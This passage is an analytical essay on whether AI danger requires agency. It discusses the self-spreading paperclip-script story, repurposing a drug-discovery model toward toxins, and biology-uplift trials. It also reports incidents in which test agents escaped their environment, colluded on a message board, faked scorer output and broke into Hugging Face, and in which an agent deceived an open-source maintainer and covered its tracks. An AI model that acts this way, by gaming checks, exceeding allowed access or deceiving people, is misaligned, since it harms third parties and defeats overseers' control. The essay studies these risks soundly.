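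*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) presents this objection as a story. A developer has built a language model with excellent intuition and has checked every reason to fear it. The model has no wants, keeps no memory between answers, and can't do more coherent thinking than a person could in about ten seconds. It doesn't know what day it is or what computer it is running on.

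The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model sensibly suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it replies with a short script that does the following:

1. Tell the model that it is part of a script for getting as many paperclips as possible by tomorrow, and that the script can call the model again.
2. Ask the model for a list of ideas.
3. For each idea, ask the model for code that would put it into practice.
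4. Run that code.

To write the script, the model only had to recognise that language models can turn ideas into simple programs, and that this might be a good way to get paperclips. It didn't need a secret motive. The developer reads the script, dislikes the idea of running unknown code, and goes back to work.

Veedrac then imagines that the developer runs the script. It might crash, because the model guessed the name of the program used to call it. The script as printed also misspells a variable, so the idea would be missing from every request for code. But the script might also work well enough to send thousands of emails and place a dozen orders.

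In the worst version, one copy of the model detects that the copies aren't coordinating and writes a program that shows later copies how much time is left. Other copies write better versions of the whole script. The programs spread to other computers on the local network, using a command found in the developer's history. One branch starts recording its results in a database, becomes far better organised than the rest and shuts them down. Eventually an enormous system is pursuing paperclips, although the model inside it is no more intelligent than before and still has no goals.

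The formula for worms gives a rough idea of when this could happen. Suppose each program asks for ten ideas. If 5% of those ideas become working programs that also ask for ten ideas, each program produces an average of 0.5 successors, and the process dies out. If 20% do, each produces an average of two, and the process grows. A fairly modest improvement in the model could therefore be enough to make the process grow instead of dying out. Running it could also become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by a factor of at least four a year if current trends continue, so a run that costs $10,000 today would cost about $2.44 or less in six years.

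According to Veedrac, the story shows that the danger comes from "optimality", meaning being extremely good at general tasks. The story includes an agent because building one is an effective way to get paperclips. In the title's metaphor, agents are the teeth and the tiger is whatever makes such effective answers available.

If the script called a random byte generator instead of the model and ran the output, it would be a blind fuzzer connected to a command shell. It might delete some files, but it wouldn't get any paperclips. The loop and the access are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the model's capability. But without the script, the capable model only produces text. In this story, the danger requires the model's capability, the script and permission to run code.

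The first version of the script is barely an agent by the definition used here, since it tries each idea once and never checks the results. Later copies become agents when they start to measure the time left and change their plans. That is also when the script becomes really dangerous, as a defender of the agency explanation would expect.

In the main version of the story, the developer doesn't run the script, and nothing bad happens. Veedrac also concedes that refusing was easy because nothing was trying to change the developer's mind. An intelligent agent that wanted the script to run would have made refusing much harder, perhaps by hiding the dangerous line or waiting for a more careless user. So a system without goals is a good deal safer than an agent with the same abilities, provided someone reads the output and is willing to reject it.

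A model like this might not offer the script at all. Veedrac says that nothing in its training rewarded answers this much better than the ones it learned from, and calls it a coincidence that building an agent is such a good answer. A model that predicts human text would more often suggest a wholesaler. The story is more believable for a system that searches hard for the best possible answer, and Bengio and colleagues share this worry about their own design, the Scientist AI. Their worry is the random-plan argument applied to a far better source of plans. They write that if users ask the Scientist AI for plans and keep those most likely to succeed, the dangers of a goal-seeking system could return without anyone having given it a goal.

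### When the answer itself is dangerous

In Veedrac's story, if the developer forbids the model to suggest scripts that call it, the model suggests getting a different model and asking that one to write the script. If the developer goes further and asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory for a year, the model helps invent nanotechnology that builds copies of itself. The factory stays under human control, but sending it the wrong string of bits would now kill everyone. If the developer asks only for improvements to ordinary technology, the model makes computers so much better that someone else soon builds a dangerous AI.

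The last of these examples is weaker than the others because its reasoning applies to anyone who improves computers. Human engineers have done that for decades, and it would be odd to call each of them an existential danger for it. If better computers lead to a catastrophe through somebody else's agent, the agent still looks like the more direct cause.

The nanotechnology example is more troubling because well-meaning people follow a model's honest advice and build a machine that could cause a catastrophe if it received a short message. As with the pump controller, a long secret key would stop random noise from triggering the machine, but it wouldn't stop people who had the key or could steal it. Once the machines began to copy themselves, they could persist as a computer worm does, without a goal anywhere in the process.

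Karnofsky would answer that a good tool displays the likely effects of its advice along with the advice. The factory's owners could ask what might go wrong, which is the kind of question the Scientist AI is meant to answer. A system without goals has no reason to play down the risk, though an agent might. This advantage would probably prevent many accidents that people could foresee if they thought to ask.

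Checking a tool's advice before acting on it works less well when the advice is hard to understand. One commenter on Karnofsky's objection joked about a tool that, asked how to bring peace on earth, displays only an instruction to press Enter. Two years later, only the crickets are left. A better tool would describe that outcome in advance. But a plan for a new technology may have thousands of effects, and to choose well which ones to mention, a system needs a fairly good idea of what people care about. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty with the Outcome Pump.

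The objection weakens premise 2 less. That premise says that only a system that adapts to obstacles reliably produces harm that persists against opposition. Veedrac almost restates it, because Veedrac thinks that almost nothing except an agent could reliably destroy humanity, and that every dangerous model will end up doing it through agents, whatever it was at the start. The disagreement is about what people should avoid building. Not building agents is enough if the danger comes from agents. But if very capable systems make agents and other dangerous machines easy to build, people also have to keep refusing the answers that lead to them, and one person accepting such an answer may be enough to cause the harm.

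## A molecule generator in human hands

In most of the cases so far, people contributed to the harm by accident. They trusted a faulty chip, or installed an update on only seven of eight servers. But a user may also intend harm. The program then needs no goal of its own, because the user has one and can look for another way when something blocks the first attempt. So even if premise 2 is true and lasting harm needs something that adapts, the user can do all the adapting.

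### Reversing part of a score

In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the American drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying, "The thought had never previously struck us".

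The company had a program that proposed new molecules and scored them, normally giving lower scores to those it predicted to be toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. The program produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the program predicted that some of these were deadlier than an existing nerve agent.

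The team made none of the molecules. The list disturbed them enough that they decided not to narrow it further, even on a computer.

Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The program had its usual capability and access, and no more agency than before. It was "retargetable", in the sense used in the power-seeking theorems, and people chose the new target. Yet a list of likely poisons is clearly more worrying than a list of likely medicines, and only the users' choice of goal explains the difference.

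It is less clear how much the list would have helped anyone. A weapons maker would have learned nothing new from the known weapons on it. The new molecules were only predictions, and a search for the highest scores tends to find molecules that the model scores too highly. A user would still have had to make a substance, test it and deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that getting candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

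Since then, researchers have shown that some AI-generated biological designs work when made. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced 16 working viruses with AI-composed genomes. These viruses infect only bacteria, and expert laboratories produced them. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author of the toxic-molecule paper, says in Digi24's Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI amplifies the expertise of groups that already have laboratories but doesn't remove the need for it.

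### 153 novices in a laboratory

Language models might help people who lack that expertise. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a model that answers such questions well may still be unable to get a beginner through an experiment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet.

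Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items.

Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

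Because so few people finished, the trial could also have missed a fairly large benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten of the 77 should have finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. They had expected many more successes.

Other measures slightly favoured the group with the models, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. More of that group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they planned only after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

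People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from watching and practising. Another is that the models were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

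In November 2026 a reanalysis gave the second explanation more support. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. In the original count, 56 people with language models had requested the right pieces but only 12 (21%) finished the task, which seemed to point to a lack of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%.

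Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the 29 who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. But it suggests that the trial is a poor guide to how much newer models can help a beginner.

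Beginners using a language model also seem to do worse than the model can do on its own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on biology problems that need only a computer, and found that the models helped substantially. The samples were small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 doing the programming ones. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times, experts scored an average of 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

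Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial shows that such skills are hard to acquire alone in eight weeks. A determined person could spend longer learning them, but would also have to find the fully equipped laboratory and all the materials that the trial supplied.

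Even a large benefit to novices might not raise the overall risk in proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. These figures fit together if a quarter of the risk grows with novices' skill and the rest stays the same:

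¾ + ¼ × 5 = 2.

With the same split, the 1.4-fold benefit from the pooled analysis would raise the risk by 10%.

### When a person does the planning

Carlsmith requires the AI system itself to have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, but a person could supply the planning and awareness.

In Nick Bostrom's paperclip story, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips plans its own rise to power and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. If the system were instead superb at every task someone gave it but had no strategy, a person who wanted power could supply the strategy. That person would break the project into tasks, decide when to act and when to hide, deal with anyone who interfered, and put the system to work in more and more places. Everyone else could end up permanently powerless, as in the original story.

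A weaker version of this has already happened with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers supplied all of its strategy, along with years of planning and detailed intelligence about the target.

Some evidence also suggests that users do the adapting. Digi24 describes five cases that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in September 2026. Researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, and some found ways round its restrictions after the system blocked their first requests. The researchers' intentions are uncertain because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own.

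This kind of catastrophe could come first if capable systems arrive before systems that can plan strategically for themselves. It also depends on fewer assumptions about the AI. But it requires a person who is both willing and able to direct the system, and such people are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people with the motive to build a biological weapon seldom have the expertise and resources, and that AI could narrow this gap.

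As a rough illustration, suppose that one person in a million has the motive, one in 10,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated. Then one person in 10 billion has both, or about one person in a world of 8 billion. If a program gave the skill to one person in 100, there would be about 80 such people, even though nobody's motives had changed and the program had none of its own.

### Agency in the user

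One could argue that none of this counts against the agency explanation, because the person and the system together can plan, adapt and seek power, and so together are an agent. On this view, danger still requires agency, but the agent is the pair rather than the system alone.

The usual reply is that its location makes a practical difference, in three ways:

- **Prevention.** Governments can restrict access to a dangerous tool and punish people who misuse it. To prevent an AI system from having dangerous goals, developers have to solve a technical problem.
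- **Detection.** A person directing a system has to send instructions, move money and obtain materials, and investigators may notice. An AI system that does its planning internally may leave fewer traces.
- **Scale.** One person can direct only so many systems at once. Systems that direct themselves don't have that limit.

The point about prevention seems right. The proposals that followed the toxic-molecule experiment, such as screening users before giving them access to a model, make sense only if the danger is human misuse.

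The point about detection is weaker, because a capable system could replace accomplices. A plot that needs ten specialists can fail if one of them talks to the police. If a program does the specialists' work, the plotter has to recruit fewer people who might talk.

Scale matters much less for releasing a pathogen than for a project that needs constant direction, like taking control of a country. A pathogen copies itself after release, so one person would have to succeed only once, and nobody would need to direct the spread.

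These differences don't settle whether the agency explanation is true, but changing one thing at a time helps to test it. A hostile person is far more dangerous with a system that can reliably guide them through making a pathogen than with a fuzzer. The person is equally goal-directed in both cases, so the added danger comes from the program's capability. The same molecule generator is also more dangerous when used by someone who wants to poison people than by a drug company, because the user's goal is different.

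Misuse shows that a program can be dangerous without being an agent. It leaves open whether a catastrophe needs an agent somewhere, since the user is an agent, but a faulty chip in a fully automatic launch system could cause one with no agent involved. Even if every catastrophe did need an agent, that would be little help in deciding which programs to worry about, because almost any program can have a hostile user.

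Contrary to some of the usual advice, more agency could make a capable program safer from misuse, provided its goals really are good. A system without goals, such as the Scientist AI, has no reason of its own to refuse a poisoner's question, so its designers have to add a separate check. An agent with good goals might refuse because it predicts how the answer would be used.

### A fuzzer in hostile hands

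Attackers use fuzzers because a crash may reveal a flaw that lets them into a system. But they still have to do most of the work themselves. They have to find out what caused the crash, determine whether the fault gives them any control over the program, write an attack that uses it, and get that attack to a machine worth attacking.

Like a fuzzer, a molecule generator leaves its user with a lot to do, so that can't be the whole reason a fuzzer seems less worrying. It also matters what happens if the user succeeds.

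| Program | What it gives a hostile user | What the user must add | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Inputs that crash a program | An attack that uses the fault, and a way to deliver it | Defenders can fix the fault on every machine |
| Molecule generator | Molecules with high predicted toxicity | Production, testing and delivery | A chemical doesn't copy itself |
| Language model that helps with biology | Advice on laboratory work | Materials, equipment and practical skill | Possibly very little, if a pathogen spreads faster than people can respond |

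Defenders can run the same fuzzer as attackers, and often have the advantage of the source code. Once they find a flaw, a single fix can protect every machine that installs it. Protecting people's bodies is much harder, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than most software fixes.

The molecule generator is still some way from causing a catastrophe in the sense used here. Even if one of its new molecules worked as predicted, an attacker would need more of it for each additional group of victims. It could kill many people in one place, but killing a large part of humanity would take an enormous supply. A pathogen doesn't have this limit, so the evidence about novices in laboratories matters more for the largest risks than the 40,000 molecules do.

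An attacker could also use a flaw found with a fuzzer to make a program that copies itself, as the Morris worm did by exploiting flaws in UNIX. The harm would mostly stay inside computers, unless those computers controlled something dangerous. For now, turning a crash into a worm depends in large part on the attacker's skill, and an AI system that could both find a flaw and write the attack would supply much of that skill.

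## Language-model agents given a fuzzer's job

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can run as an agent and could both find a flaw and write an attack that exploits it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe spending several weeks giving it much the same job as a fuzzer. Three months later, other agents doing similar work attacked real companies and people, although nobody had asked them to. Premise 3 is that goal-directed systems adapt to obstacles, and these cases are some of the best evidence on whether real ones do.

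### A flaw that random changes missed

Nearly every major service that handles video relies on the FFmpeg library to decode it. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg with millions of random video files and written papers on how to fuzz libraries like it. Mythos Preview still found a flaw that had been there for 16 years and came from a mistake made in 2003.

In H.264, a common video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The highest number that fits in the table, 65,535, also means "no slice". A real video has a handful of slices per frame, so this normally does no harm. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number that means "no slice". FFmpeg then treats the two as the same, writes to memory it shouldn't, and crashes.

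A fuzzer could run the faulty line five million times and find nothing if every file had only a few slices. Coverage guidance doesn't help much, because the fuzzer has already reached that code. AFL also treats all execution counts of 128 or more alike, so it doesn't favor a file with 1,000 slices over one with 200.

Suppose that one random change in a thousand doubles the number of slices, and that the fuzzer makes a hundred changes to each file. Starting from four slices, it can reach 128 in a few hundred tries, because it keeps files that show progress. It doesn't register the remaining nine doublings as progress, so all nine would have to happen in the same try. That takes about 600 trillion tries, or roughly a thousand years at the speed of Zalewski's JPEG experiment. A tester could add a rule that copies slices thousands of times, but would first need a reason to suspect that the number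 of slices mattered.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a copy of the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, with a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." In a typical run, the agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It can add its own debugging code and try again. Unlike AFL, someone who notices that the table has less room than the slice counter can work out what kind of video would trigger the flaw before making one.

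This method is expensive compared with fuzzing. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000, though they also found other flaws. The 16-year-old flaw wasn't critical, since Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

The difference in skill is clearer in what the models do after finding a crash. Carlini and colleagues also ran their models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that already fuzzes them, and graded the worst crash from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 produced something like 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, one in the middle grade and none in the worst, where the attacker takes full control of the program. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the two mildest grades, slightly more than twice as many, along with a handful in the next two and ten in the worst.

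Mythos Preview could also do much of the work a fuzzer leaves to its user after a crash. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

### What outsiders could check

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, the model's developer. When Carlini and colleagues published them, more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them. It instead published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let readers check later that nobody has altered them. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

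In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and his coauthor David Lie object that this doesn't show how often the model raises a false alarm. Researchers who studied similar models found that the ones that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible bugs in correct code. Schneier and Lie add that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models that anyone can use.

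The first objection is weaker for FFmpeg. A standard tool detects when a program misuses memory, so a crash of this kind can't be the agent's invention, and Carlini and colleagues report no false positives there. The second objection is about how unusual Mythos Preview is. If cheaper models can also do the work, the comparison with fuzzers becomes more important.

According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W* (2026), the outside security firm Ada Logics did confirm another FFmpeg flaw credited to the model, this one in an audio decoder, and judged it highly severe, and FFmpeg's code now contains a fix. A fuzzer produced the input that triggered the flaw. An agent can use a fuzzer as a tool, much as a human tester does, and then work out what the crashes mean. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* describes a third FFmpeg flaw, disclosed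 by the company JFrog, that had also gone undetected through 16 years of automated testing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof that it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone.

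The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board. The agents got outside their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

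OpenAI ran the agents without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their best. It also left out the standing instructions it gives its products and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

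The trouble seems to have started with tasks that had no proper solution. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. But these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get past this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't set one up, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

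### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most recruits. They had an AI model read the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes as it decides what to do, and classify each agent's reason or reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
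| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents wrote down these reasons, which may not be what caused their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also didn't have time to check the sorting in detail. OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as an attempt to steal solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test. Neither account suggests the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who works there, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

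The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Few agents showed restraint. One declined to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

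Instrumental convergence predicts some of this behaviour better than the rest. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought infrastructure or login details, which help with many tasks. The thesis also predicts that agents will usually try to keep running, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," although it had a large budget left. It had already seen its flag and expected the scorer to disqualify it. Continuing to run therefore had little value for its own task, while its experiment might help hundreds of others.

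That fits Thorstad's point that an agent acts on the values it has. Wijk and colleagues also describe pressure from other agents. One agent was reluctant to give up its run but seems to have agreed after being reminded of its earlier promise.

### Did the agents resist people?

The agents easily found ways around automated checks. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, all in small tests, in which an agent had faked some of the recorded output to fool the automated scorer. They found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people.

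Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI interrupted the agents once before the attack, after an outage on 4 July. It took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' access and started a fresh copy, which erased an earlier message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

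This looks like harm persisting despite opposition, although the new agents weren't continuing an old plan. OpenAI says it trained the research model while such boards existed. It also found cases where training rewarded agents for getting answers in unintended ways, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. So selection during training probably preserved the habit even though OpenAI had erased the messages.

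The end of the attack is less informative. Many agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, apparently because something outside shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of these agents wrote that they would wait for access to return, and one told the others that its login no longer worked. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, a week after it ended, so nobody there was trying to stop them during the attack.

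The investigation has limits that could affect these conclusions. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They say its summaries may have been too charitable and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

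### Ten runs in Britain

The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a better example of an agent adapting to a person. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. Those 44 clean runs don't prove that the other models are safe, because even if they misbehaved in 5% of runs, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no such actions.

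AISI stresses that these agents didn't escape. It had given them internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to test their full abilities. It hadn't told the agents not to manipulate people online, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent engaging in sustained and potentially deceptive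 behaviour towards a real person without being specifically asked to.

This is the worrying behavior described in premise 2. A person opposed the agent, and the agent changed its approach in response. A fuzzer whose file fails a check will try other files, but it won't look up who wrote the check. Still, the attempt failed, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. It found no resulting real-world harm, although it thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

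Goal pursuit doesn't explain everything the agents did. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research. A more accurate agent with the same goal would have left them alone. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world. If an agent thought everyone it contacted was part of the exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

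In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, much like the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so they weren't always responding to being blocked. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". These agents closely resemble the Outcome Pump, except that they chose how to achieve the requested outcome.

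Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports further attempts in July, some of them successful. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports make it unlikely that one company's set-up fully explains the behaviour, but they don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

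### An agent told to destroy humanity

ChaosGPT had a much worse goal but did much less, and it harmed nobody. In April 2023 an anonymous user told Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks in a loop, to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter, and asked another AI agent for help. When that agent refused, ChaosGPT tried to persuade it, failed, and went back to searching the web.

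ChaosGPT is usually taken to show that agency without capability is harmless. That seems right, though incomplete, and it fits Carlsmith's conditions. ChaosGPT even looked for another route when the other agent blocked it, but it wasn't good enough at anything that would have brought it closer to its goal.

But ChaosGPT isn't a very clean case of high agency and low capability, because its agency was probably low too. Although its instructions gave it a terrible goal, it planned badly and couldn't stick to a project for long. It also had limited access and could do little besides search, write files and post messages.

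The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, had the harmless goal of passing a test, but they broke into another company. How harmful an agent's stated goal sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it will do, since a skilled agent with an ordinary goal can do more damage than an incompetent one whose goal is to kill everybody.

### Agency and capability rise together

These cases are hard to use as evidence for the agency explanation because the systems differ in several ways at once.

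| System | Agency | Capability | Access | Harm outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | Adapts only to its coverage record | Finds crashes | The target and the test computer | Occasional hardware damage or lost files |
| ChaosGPT | Pursues a stated goal, but plans badly | Very low for its goal | Web searches and a Twitter account | None |
| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg | High | High | A copy of the program, with no internet | None reported |
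| OpenAI's agents | High | High | The internet, once outside the test | A break-in at a real company |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | High | High | The open internet | Failed attacks on real people |

Agency and capability both increase from AFL to the agents of July 2026, so either could explain the increase in harm. Access also varies, and the third row suggests that it matters a lot.

Developers can't easily raise agency and capability separately. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". Autonomy is close to what agency means here. OpenAI says that complex tasks require models that can work persistently for a long time. Tests of capability also partly measure agency, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle will do badly on most hard tests.

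Three comparisons at OpenAI help separate agency from capability because they vary how hard an agent pursues its goal, or whether anything blocks it, much more than they vary its skill.

The first comparison is between tasks. The same models, with the same skill, worked on both solved and unsolved tasks, but agents with unsolved tasks were much more likely to end up on the message board. This is good evidence that blocking a goal-directed system makes it look elsewhere, though it isn't perfect, because agents on hard tasks also work for longer, and OpenAI found that longer runs gave them more chance to go wrong.

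Instructions also matter. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise computers it shouldn't touch, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's products. The model presumably knows as much about hacking as before. So high capability doesn't by itself produce an attack, and developers can often make a capable agent safer without making it less skilled. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, though, and a hundredfold drop may be less reassuring than it sounds, because it would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and a single agent found both the working logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

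The third comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, which was about the same size but trained for persistence and teamwork. The research model powered most of the attackers, as we would expect if persistence were the problem. But OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it launched with each model, so we can't compare the share of each model's agents that attacked.

Skill made a difference at a later stage. ChaosGPT and the agents at OpenAI both tried another route when something blocked them, but only OpenAI's agents found routes that worked. A simple way to write this is

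P(harm) = *t* × *s*,

where *t* is the chance that a blocked system tries a harmful route and *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. For a fuzzer that can't represent anything outside its target, *t* is practically zero except by accident. For ChaosGPT, *t* was high, but *s* was practically zero. If a new model has ten times the *t* and ten times the *s* of an old one, the chance of harm rises a hundredfold. Asking which of the two caused the increase is then like asking whether a field is large because of its length or its width.

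In practice, *t* and *s* also affect each other. More skill can raise *t*, because a system can't try a route it isn't skilled enough to see. Agents on the message board joined the attack much faster once one of them had found a way in. But more skill can also lower *t*, because a better agent solves more tasks as intended and has less reason to look for another way.

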